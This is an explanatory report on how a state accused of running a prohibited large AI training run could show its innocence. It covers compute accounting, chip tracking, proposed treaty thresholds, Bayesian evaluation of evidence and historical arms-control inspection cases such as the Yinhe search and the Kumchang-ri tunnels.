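# How a state accused of prohibited AI training could prove its innocence without revealing secrets

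## The accusation, the rule it rests on and the secrets at stake

Companies build advanced AI models by running very large computations on specialised chips. Some researchers want states to agree on limits to these computations, because the largest tend to produce the most capable models. Under any such agreement, one state may wrongly accuse another of running a forbidden computation, a problem familiar from arms control. The accused state then has to show that no such computation took place in its buildings, even though the machines there also hold commercial and military secrets it has good reason to keep. Whether it can do so depends partly on the technology and partly on how the rule is written.

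### Training, inference and the counting of FLOP

A modern AI model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights, starting from random values. The developer runs a batch of text or other data through the model, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times. During inference, which comes after training, users send questions to the finished model and the chips compute answers without changing the weights.

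Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation is a FLOP. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for every weight and every token of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one), roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For a model with N weights and D tokens of data,

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D.

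Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that many policy proposals use as a unit, has a rated peak of about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a real run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a single chip would need about 500 years, and 4,000 chips would need about six and a half weeks.

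In the usual method, the chips must combine their corrections after every cycle instead of working through their shares separately until the end. The developer therefore needs fast network links between them, as well as a great deal of electricity and cooling. An installation of this kind is called a cluster.

Training and inference overlap more than their definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make attempts like the good ones more likely. The chips perform inference to write these attempts, which can take up much of the training run.

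### Rules that exist only on paper

As of early December 2026, no agreement between states limits AI training. The United States and China are holding talks on other AI issues. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces these talks to the May summit in Beijing between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first official dialogue took place in September, during a round of trade consultations. After a second summit late that month, the two governments agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to VOA.

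The next round of talks was due in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to discuss pre-release model testing, human control and incident alerts, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). 玉渊谭天, a Chinese state-television commentary account, listed risk grading, incident reporting and a wider role for other countries in its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Neither agenda includes a limit on training. The Taiwanese outlet UDN gave 27 November as the confirmed date in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but in early December it was still unclear whether the officials had met that day.

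Trump and Xi did reach one understanding when they met in Shenzhen in mid-November, that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) added that neither side had explained how it would work. On the same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A binding cap on training therefore looks distant, and any account of an accusation under such a cap has to rely on proposals.

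One detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every cognitive task. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and let anyone carry out smaller runs without approval.

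These limits are low. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would have covered both. They justify the caution by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, so a fixed FLOP limit would permit steadily more capable models. They therefore propose restricting research on algorithms too and letting the parties revise the thresholds.

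The coalition could not enforce the FLOP limits without knowing where the chips were, so it would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factories, and monitor what the chips do, at first through inspectors with continuing physical access. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the working rate assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the cap gives good protection against the banned runs. It gives much less protection against runs in the middle tier, because the same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks.

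In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers a milder rule under which the United States and China would agree only to warn each other. Each would declare in advance any training run on covered chips above a set amount of computation, for which Daley gives no figure. Such a run would be a breach unless its owner had declared it and accepted monitoring. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for access to a site when the evidence suggested a violation.

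Development could continue under this rule, which makes it easier to accept than a ban. Daley concedes that the rule may still not appeal to the leading state. Both sides gain from warning if a small lead in AI is likely to fade, but the leader has little reason to reveal its plans if a large lead could become permanent.

The two rules also lead to different accusations. The draft ban prohibits a run above 10^24 FLOP even if it is conducted openly, whereas Daley's rule allows the same run if it is declared. Under Daley's rule, an accused state could therefore sometimes answer the charge by pointing to a declaration it had already made. A state that made no large run faces much the same task under either rule.

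On 24 November 2026 twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum, an organisation that supports international exchange on AI safety. The paper examines how broad aims of AI governance can become concrete claims that another country could check. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary. The tools available to an accused state fit these categories fairly naturally: inspections and audits by people, mathematical or cryptographic proofs about a computation, and monitoring equipment built into chips and data centres. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements the United States and China could both accept will take more research and testing, along with work with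 public authorities and industry.

There is a case for doing that work well before any treaty exists. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. He doubts that there is as much time to prepare for AI.

### What an innocent state has to protect

The simplest defence would be to open the site and hand over everything. Few states would do it, even with nothing to confess, because a large cluster holds or reveals secrets of several kinds:

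- The weights of its models. They are the finished product of a run that may have cost a fortune, and whoever copies the file has the model.
- Training data, including its selection and preparation, which a developer may have spent years on or licensed under terms that forbid passing it on.
- Algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the methods of training it. A rival that learned them could get more from the chips it already has.
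- Customers' data. Chips that serve users process their questions, documents and program code, and the operator may have a legal duty to keep these private.
- Military and intelligence workloads, a workload being any job that runs on the cluster. The bare fact that a certain building does such work can be secret.
- The speed at which the state can mobilise computing power in an emergency, and the bottlenecks that would slow it down.

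The last of these is easy to overlook because no file contains it. Daley observes that a monitor who wanted only to check a threshold might ask about chip inventories, connections between chips, utilisation and network traffic, and could learn from the answers how fast a country can mobilise and how a leading laboratory organises its work. A series of harmless-looking reports on total chip use may also reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a record of outages shows how reliable the national computing base is. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival could extract from stored data years later with better analytical tools.

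States have refused inspections over such fears before. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were useful because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they also created opportunities for espionage. Daley recounts that the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information through verification as one of the drawbacks of their own plan.

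### Why lawful work can look guilty

From outside, a rival can see or estimate the size of a cluster's building, the power it draws, the heat it gives off and perhaps the number of chips delivered. These signs are hard to hide, which is why many researchers think limits on training can be enforced at all. The signs indicate how much computing a site could have done, but not what it was for, because the same chips can train a model one week, serve users the next and simulate a nuclear weapon after that.

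Daley places AI clusters between two older cases, drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and has few other uses, so a rival can learn a lot by counting silos in satellite images. A fermenter in a biotechnology plant may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an outsider cannot tell which. An AI cluster is easy to see, like a silo, but has many possible uses, like a fermenter. A rival may therefore be right that an enormous computation took place but mistaken about its purpose.

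The pattern of power use helps a little in identifying training. A training run tends to load its chips heavily and steadily for weeks, while a public chatbot is busier when its users are awake. But running inference in bulk, for instance to process an archive of documents, can also produce a steady load. Large physics simulations can keep thousands of chips busy for long periods too, and they exchange results over fast links much as training does. Unbroken heavy use might therefore be fairly strong evidence of training in a country with few other large computing jobs, but it is weak evidence against a state that runs big commercial services and a weapons laboratory.

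### An imagined case

Suppose two rival states have accepted a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. One of them has a site with 10,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100, and the site draws heavy power for 60 days. The rival notices and alleges a prohibited training run. The accused state denies it and says the chips were running inference and classified simulations the whole time. Technical papers call the accused state the prover. The verifier is the party that checks its claims, either the rival or an international body.

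Suppose also that the owner is telling the truth. The accusation is still reasonable, because 10,000 chips could have completed a run well above the limit in that time, and a guilty state would have issued the same denial. Each part of the explanation is hard to prove. The inference records contain customers' data, and a verifier might need some access to the model's weights to confirm that the answers came from an existing model. The simulations are even harder to prove, because the accused state cannot show the program or its inputs and may not want to admit what it was simulating. It still has to account for them, because the rival can suppose that the banned run took place during any unexplained chip time.

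## What exactly has to be proved

In the imagined case, a state with a 10,000-chip site denies that a banned training run took place there. Its denial could mean any of three things:

- The workload was lawful. A particular job was what its owner says it was, and it kept to the rules.
- Nothing else ran on the cluster. The jobs that the owner has described make up all the work the chips did, or nearly all.
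- No prohibited run took place anywhere in the country.

The workload claim is the easiest to support, because somebody can in principle examine the program, the data and the result. The site claim is a negative, but a bounded one. The building holds a known number of chips, which can do only so much work in 60 days, so the owner can go through the jobs and see how much capacity is unaccounted for. The country claim is unbounded, because nobody has a complete list of the places where a run could have happened. A state can clear every site it knows of and still not have proved the claim.

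*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides the problem in much the same way from the verifier's side. It starts from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and asks whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. The verifier checks that declared jobs ran as described, that those jobs obeyed the rules, that declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that no large undeclared clusters exist. If all four are true, no large violation took place.

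However, a cheater needs only one gap, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. An innocent state also has a problem, because however well it accounts for its known sites, a determined accuser can still say it might have an unknown one.

### What each accusation calls for

What the state has to prove therefore depends largely on what the accuser alleges. Suppose a state declared a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit, and the rival believes the run exceeded it. The workload claim is enough to answer this accusation. By the 6 × N × D rule, training a model with 20 billion weights on 6.7 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the owner has to show that the model and the data were that size. The verifier would also want to check that the model now in use is the one at the end of the training record, in case somebody trained it further elsewhere.

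The charge in the imagined case is an undeclared run at a known site, so the owner has to prove the site claim. This means supporting a workload claim for almost every large job on the cluster and then showing that together the jobs account for the cluster's total computation.

If the accuser alleges a secret site, only the claim about the whole country answers the accusation. The accused state could open every known data centre to inspectors without refuting it, because the alleged site is not one of them.

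A state may also be accused of using forbidden methods or data in a run of permitted size. It would again have to prove a workload claim, but FLOP counts can't support this one. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research on training methods, and another agreement might, for example, ban training on certain biological sequences. The owner can show what most of a run consisted of, but showing that it contained no forbidden material is much harder, because even 1% of a 15-trillion-token data set is 150 billion tokens. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule on 90% of a large model's training data, but they don't claim this for a rule on all of it, because a breach might take very little computation. To check for restricted research, Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other sources.

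### Accounting for the imagined site

The site claim rests on compute accounting, which means matching the work a cluster could have done against the work its owner says it did. If every chip had run at its rated peak for all 60 days, the site would have done

10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A banned run of 10^24 FLOP is about 2% of what the site could have done in 60 days at peak speed. At a more realistic 40% of peak, the site could have done about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the banned run would be nearly 5% of that. The owner has to account for about 95 to 98% of the work the site could have done before it can say that there was no room for the run. At the 40% rate, the run would have occupied the whole site for just under three days, or about 480 of its chips for all 60 days.

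A cautious verifier would choose the stricter figure or an even stricter one. Baker and colleagues put chip utilisation at below 1% to around 90% of peak, depending on the job, with about 50% common in training. Some developers also train in a less precise number format, for which Nvidia rates the H100 at about twice the speed. Using that format would halve both percentages.

The share also depends on the limit and the size of the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips. Four of them would ban training above a set total: 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the remaining two. The table also includes 10^22 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would begin to require approval. For each limit, it shows the share of a site's work over 60 days that a run of that size would take up, with the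 chips running at 40% of peak.

| Limit on training | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 48% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 10^25 FLOP | impossible | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10^27 FLOP | impossible | impossible | impossible |

If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, the accused state could clear its 10,000-chip site by letting inspectors count the chips, because a run that large would have taken the site nearly eight years. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take the site only 42 minutes, and it is hard to imagine records complete enough to exclude it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft by Scher and colleagues also forbids further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP, an amount the site could complete in about seven hours. If the rival alleged a 10^24 FLOP run at some point in the past year, instead of in a particular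 60 days, the run's share of the site's computing capacity over the alleged period would fall from 4.8% to 0.8%.

Accounting for 95% of the work is hard because no meter shows how many operations a chip has done. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to estimate this. In the simplest, the verifier counts the hours for which chips were active, here 14.4 million chip-hours if all of them were busy throughout. It then calculates how many chip-hours an efficient operator would have needed for the operations in each job it has checked, and treats the remaining chip-hours as unexplained. The verifier has to assume efficiency because otherwise an owner could understate how efficiently its declared jobs ran and use the spare time for undeclared work.

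This assumption penalizes an honest owner with mediocre software. Suppose that inference occupied 6,000 of the 10,000 chips throughout and reached 20% of peak, while the verifier assumes that a good operator would have reached 25%. The verifier then credits only four-fifths of those chip-hours. The uncredited fifth is 12% of the site's total, enough for two and a half banned runs, even though the owner did nothing improper. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume an efficiency operators can achieve in practice, help the owner reach it, and compare the chips' power use with the pattern the declared jobs should produce. These steps should narrow the gap, but a 5% margin leaves little room for error.

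The classified simulations are also a problem, because if they took a fifth of the chip-hours and nobody may examine them, that unexplained computing would be enough for about four banned runs. But under a ban that covers only training, as Baker and colleagues point out, the owner only has to show how much of the computing went to other purposes, not what it was simulating. A verifier might recognise a simulation as something other than AI from its code or from the way data moved between the chips. In future the state could also run such work on chips that are not specialised for AI, so that it would not have to be accounted for at all.

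The right wiring between the inference chips could leave the owner with much less to prove about the questions and answers they processed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Text passes easily through the slow links, but the corrections that chips exchange in training cannot pass quickly enough to be useful. Even at peak speed, 128 chips could do only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP in 60 days, so no group could have completed the banned run alone.

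### Sites that nobody has declared

Even a perfect account of the 10,000 chips would not settle the claim about the whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, examine how large a site has to be before outsiders can expect to find it. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. They cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below.

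They conclude that outsiders can find most sites with more than about 10,000 chips if the owner makes no effort to hide them. They cannot rule out that an owner who tried could hide a site of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. They add that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public material, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Satellites would probably miss a training run that broke a low limit. About 480 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 60 days, and 100 chips could do it in under ten months, so the run would fit in a building that doesn't stand out. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 chips more than nine months, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size would be hard to hide.

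An innocent state can offer a ledger of its chips, which is better evidence than the absence of suspicious buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. If a state can show where each of its chips went, that limits what a hidden site could contain. Global chip records currently have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

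A single state's records would have to be far more complete than that. Suppose it had acquired 500,000 H100s and could account for 99.5% of them. The missing 2,500 could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. To rule out a run of that size over a whole year, the state would have to account for all but about 80 of its chips.

Harack, Trager and colleagues acknowledge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that secret chip factories would also make the ledger misleading, but argue that a country's money and engineers are finite too, so whatever goes into known factories is not available for hidden ones. Such arguments support the country claim but cannot prove it, because they limit how much might be hidden without lowering that limit to zero.

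### How the IAEA reports a negative

The IAEA has faced the same difficulty for decades and words its conclusions carefully. Its inspectors audit the nuclear material that states declare and look for signs of undeclared facilities. In its annual statement on this work, the agency lists the states for which it found "no indication" that anyone had diverted declared material and "no indication" of undeclared material or activities. It concludes that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful use only when it can report both findings. If it lacks the access to judge undeclared activities, or has not finished its evaluation, it limits its conclusion to the declared material.

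Such a finding is only as reliable as the search behind it. Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the agency's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. Baker knows of no major failure by the stronger version. That record is itself a "no indication" finding, since the inspectors might have missed a programme that nobody has discovered yet.

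A verifier of AI agreements could use the formula and add numbers. In the imagined case, it might report that it had matched 97% of the site's work to lawful jobs and that the remaining 3%, at 40% of peak performance, was too little for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. It might also report finding no indication of an undeclared site, using methods that would probably have revealed one with more than 10,000 chips. If the assumed efficiency is right, these findings would clear the accused state of the specific charge. They would also show how large a secret site could have gone unnoticed.

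### Split runs, cheaper gains and private firms

Now suppose the accused state has two such sites and the verifier matches 97% of the work at each. The unexplained 3% comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP per site, so each site passes. But the two amounts add up to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for a banned run split between the sites. Baker and colleagues suggest accounting for this by setting stricter limits for the individual checks than for the agreement as a whole. The limits must get stricter as the number of sites grows. With 20 sites of this size, the unexplained share at each would have to stay below about 0.25%.

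How realistic this is depends on how well developers can train one model across distant data centres. Harack and colleagues deliberately and pessimistically assume that splitting the training this way loses little efficiency. If the sites lie in different countries, no state can answer the charge alone. Each can support a site claim for its own territory, but only a verifier with access to all the accounts can add up what remains. An innocent state might therefore fail to clear itself because another state refuses to cooperate.

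A rival may also infer a banned run from a very capable model that the accused state releases, arguing that only a huge run could have produced it. This is weak evidence, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. If they cut it by a factor of three each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after two years a lawful run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP would achieve what had once taken about 8 × 10^24. Daley notes that reasoning models can also gain new abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer.

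If the agreement limits only training FLOP, the accused state can fully clear itself by proving that its run stayed under the limit. The rival may still be just as worried, because it feared the model's capability more than the FLOP used to train it. If the agreement also restricts research, a state that credits better algorithms for that capability could be admitting to a different breach.

A private company might also have carried out a banned run without the government's knowledge. Under the general rules of state responsibility set out by the United Nations' International Law Commission in 2001, a state is responsible for its own organs and for private actors it instructs, directs or controls. It is not automatically responsible for everything that happens on its territory. But it can breach a separate duty to prevent or stop what private actors do, and treaties often create such duties.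 The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires each party to prohibit people on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do.

The wording of an AI agreement would thus decide what the government has to prove. If the parties promise only not to carry out banned runs themselves, the government has to show that it was not behind the company's run. If they promise that no such run will take place on their territory, the government's ignorance of the run is no defence, though it may affect the consequences. If they promise to take reasonable steps, the relevant evidence is the government's record of licensing, inspecting and prosecuting. However, Harack and colleagues observe that a state can show its laws and its enforcement of them, but would struggle to prove that it was not secretly undermining them.

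Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations as a practical test of whether a government was complicit. A government can normally be expected to discover a violation at home before foreign inspectors do, so a prompt report would count as a sign that the company acted alone, and silence as a sign of complicity. The test seems fair where the government already monitors its large clusters, but it could be harsh on a government that lacked the means to notice.

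### Whether anyone can prove the negative

Daley says, "We will not prove the negative." Baker and colleagues, by contrast, think states could become confident in checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI if research solves the technical problems they list. Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort.

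The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The optimists do not promise certainty, and Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level a verifier might accept. The optimists' case also depends on equipment that states have yet to build and install, and Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today. Daley thinks monitoring can be useful without proof if it reveals serious cheating early enough for other states to respond.

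Scale explains much of what remains. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Even 2,000 chips working for 60 days at 40% of peak would do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit in the imagined case. Baker and colleagues also warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Their optimism is therefore much better justified for a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP than for one of 10^24.

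The two sides do differ on politics. Harack and colleagues expect technology to ease the conflict between showing compliance and keeping secrets. Daley replies that better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors, so the inspected state may restrict access further. He adds that technology cannot settle how large a hidden run the verifier must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon, because the answer depends on how much risk governments will tolerate. An innocent state would be much safer if the parties agreed on those numbers before any accusation. Otherwise its accuser could dismiss even a 99% account as insufficient.

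## What makes evidence exculpatory, tested on five arms control accusations

Evidence is exculpatory if an innocent state is much more likely than a guilty one to be able to produce it. Its strength therefore depends mostly on how hard it would be for a guilty state to produce the same thing. A firm denial and a tour of a tidy data centre are both weak evidence, because a guilty government could offer them too.

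### How far a result should move a suspicion

Statisticians use the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly evidence favors innocence. For an accused state, this is the probability of seeing the evidence if the state is innocent, divided by the probability of seeing it if the state is guilty. A bare denial has a ratio of about 1, so it should leave suspicion unchanged.

Suppose a verifier starts with a 30% suspicion that the state is guilty. It then applies a test that innocent states pass 98% of the time and guilty states 20% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 4.9. If the state passes, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the remaining suspicion:

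(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.060 / 0.746 ≈ 8%.

In the same calculation with 1,000 accusations, 300 are correct and 700 are mistaken. Sixty of the guilty states and 686 of the innocent ones pass the test, so about 8% of those that pass are guilty. The other 254 states fail. Only 14 of them are innocent, but each of those 14 now appears about 94% likely to be guilty.

The result also depends on how suspicious the accuser was before the test. A rival that was 80% sure of guilt would still be 45% sure after the state passed, even if it reasoned correctly. A second test of the same quality would lower the verifier's suspicion from 8% to below 2%, but only if guilty states that passed the first test were no more likely than other guilty states to pass the second. If one deception defeats both tests, the suspicion stays at about 8%. Two records from independent sources are therefore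 much stronger evidence than two copies of the accused state's own account.

Strong evidence may also be rare. Suppose only 10% of innocent states have kept a certain record, and 1% of guilty states could produce a convincing one. If the probability of guilt starts at 30%, it should fall to about 4% when the accused state produces the record, but rise only to 32% when it cannot.

### Five tests for the accused state's evidence

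Nobody has enough past accusations to measure such probabilities for a real case. A verifier has to estimate how easily a guilty state could have come up with the same evidence, and five tests help with this:

- The evidence bears on the disputed fact. A genuine document or object is no defence if it would look the same whether or not the violation took place.
- Somebody made it at the time of the events, preferably for an ordinary purpose such as billing or maintenance. Anyone writing a record after the accusation already knows what it has to show.
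- Nobody could have altered it since. For a building or a cargo, this means that somebody can account for its condition between the alleged act and the inspection.
- It covers everything relevant, because a forbidden item could be in whatever the inspectors did not see.
- The accused state did not choose it alone.

The last test can make a large difference. In the earlier hypothetical, a banned run would have used about 5% of the 10,000-chip site's capacity. Suppose the verifier can examine 50 separate chip-hours and recognises any forbidden work it sees. A guilty owner would always pass if allowed to pick the 50, but would pass only about 8% of the time (0.95^50) if the verifier picked them at random from all the chip-hours in which the site could have worked. Random selection by the verifier therefore raises the likelihood ratio from 1 to about 13 with the same amount of evidence.

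This section applies the tests to five well-documented arms control accusations. The cases are famous rather than representative, so they can show how evidence succeeded or failed, but not how often.

### The search of the Yinhe

In July 1993, American intelligence agencies received reports that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship heading for the Persian Gulf, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. *China Rebukes U.S. Error* (Roanoke Times, 1993) reports that Washington said the ship held at least 24 containers of thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, which can be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalled in an oral history that he and his colleagues considered the information "solid gold" (excerpted in van Heijst, *Spy vs. Spy*, 2018). The CIA feared that China would get rid of the evidence if it learned of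 the suspicion, so the Americans waited until the ship had left Chinese ports to raise the matter.

China first did its own check, reported that the chemicals were not aboard and refused to let the US Navy search the ship, while American warships and aircraft followed the vessel around the Gulf. China then accepted a search led by Saudi Arabia in the port of Dammam, with American experts present. The American delegation went first to the container that US intelligence had identified and found toys and ballpoint pens. The inspectors also opened all the others, more than 600, and found none of the alleged cargo. On 4 September the State Department acknowledged that the search had found no evidence of the chemicals.

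The search clearly met the test of covering everything. If the inspectors had stopped after the first container, the Americans could have said that the container number was wrong. In an editorial, the Los Angeles Times (1993) saw no reason to doubt the finding, because American observers had been there throughout. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie et al., 2019), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, argues that a body judging such allegations needs to appear impartial. The arrangement also met this need, because a third country led the work and the accuser's own experts could see what it found.

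The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reports that some American officials still believed the chemicals had been on the ship when it left China, and told reporters privately that the crew must have unloaded or dumped them. "You can't track a ship minute by minute," one said. The search was nearly conclusive evidence of what was aboard at Dammam, but much weaker evidence of what had been aboard in mid-July, because nobody had sealed or searched the ship in between.

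There is some evidence against a secret unloading. Tkacik recalled that American military attachés watched the ship for all of its 12 hours in Jakarta. In Singapore, customs officers had found the suspect container on the ship's manifest, but the containers stood too close together for anyone to open it. Tkacik never learned whether China had planted the story to embarrass the Americans or the container had missed the ship. Di Hua, a Chinese arms control specialist then at Stanford, suggested instead that the chemicals had been on the first manifest but Chinese customs had stopped them. If he was right, the intelligence was accurate when the agencies collected it but out of date by the time the ship sailed.

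The search revealed few Chinese secrets, since the cargo was ordinary merchandise, but it caused weeks of delay and dented national pride. China demanded an apology and $13 million in damages, but Washington only called the affair "unfortunate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. Iran, the alleged customer, protested to the UN in its *Lettre datée du 6 octobre 1993, adressée au Secrétaire général* that the United States still reserved the right to act on similar accusations. The United States lost credibility, and Chinese officials used the mistake to cast doubt on a separate American charge that China had sent missile parts to Pakistan.

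### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground nuclear facility near Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from its known nuclear centre at Yongbyon. Such a facility would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea had frozen its nuclear weapons programme. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, urged caution and recommended asking for an inspection. He had seen on visits that the country used underground sites for many purposes, so a large excavation was weak evidence of a nuclear facility.

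North Korea said that the site had to do with national security but was not nuclear. It reportedly asked for $300 million in return for access, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. The Americans refused to pay and instead agreed to a project to improve potato growing. They insisted that their food aid was purely humanitarian. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* puts the food that North Korea received after the inspection at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million. The Americans could infer little about guilt from the demand for money, because a poor state with an empty tunnel would also have good reason to charge for access.

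Fourteen Americans visited the site in May 1999. The official account in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) describes an agreement that let them work "in the manner the US deemed necessary". After a guided tour, they spent two days underground, crossing the complex several times by a route and at a pace they chose. They measured and filmed every tunnel. Most of the walls were still bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the report also found the tunnels unsuitable for a plutonium production reactor. The United States concluded that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework at the time.

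The main question in this case was whether anyone had altered the evidence. North Korea had known for months that the visitors were coming, and sceptics pointed to satellite images of extra vehicles and people at the site before they arrived. The State Department replied that construction had not reached the stage where nuclear equipment would be expected, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. This was a good answer because workers can remove machines in a few nights, but it is much harder to return a finished hall to raw rock without leaving traces. The physical state of the tunnels was therefore evidence about the preceding months as well as the day of the visit, unlike the contents of the Yinhe.

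A second American team went in May 2000 and found the complex unchanged, still unfinished and empty, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). The two visits revealed to North Korea's main adversary the layout and dimensions of a site that North Korea connected with its national security. The visitors did not learn for certain what the tunnels were for.

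The result was a sound answer to the accusation about Kumchang-ri, and the United States accepted it for that site. But it could not show that the rest of the country was free of secret nuclear work, and critics noted that North Korea might still convert the tunnels later. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme elsewhere, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

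### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa had to prove that it had kept nothing from its secret nuclear weapons programme. It had built six nuclear bombs, taken them apart around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. It then gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, but did not mention the bombs. Suspicions persisted that it was holding back highly enriched uranium, the explosive material for such weapons. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the former programme and offered the IAEA full access to its sites and records.

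The agency added nuclear weapons specialists to its team. The inspectors traced the enriched uranium through the records of the organisation that made it and the one that built the bombs, and checked that the amounts sent out matched the amounts that came back. They visited former weapons buildings, interviewed people who had worked there and watched workers disable two shafts dug for nuclear tests in the Kalahari Desert. South Africa also let them ask to visit places that were not on its list, at any time "within reason".

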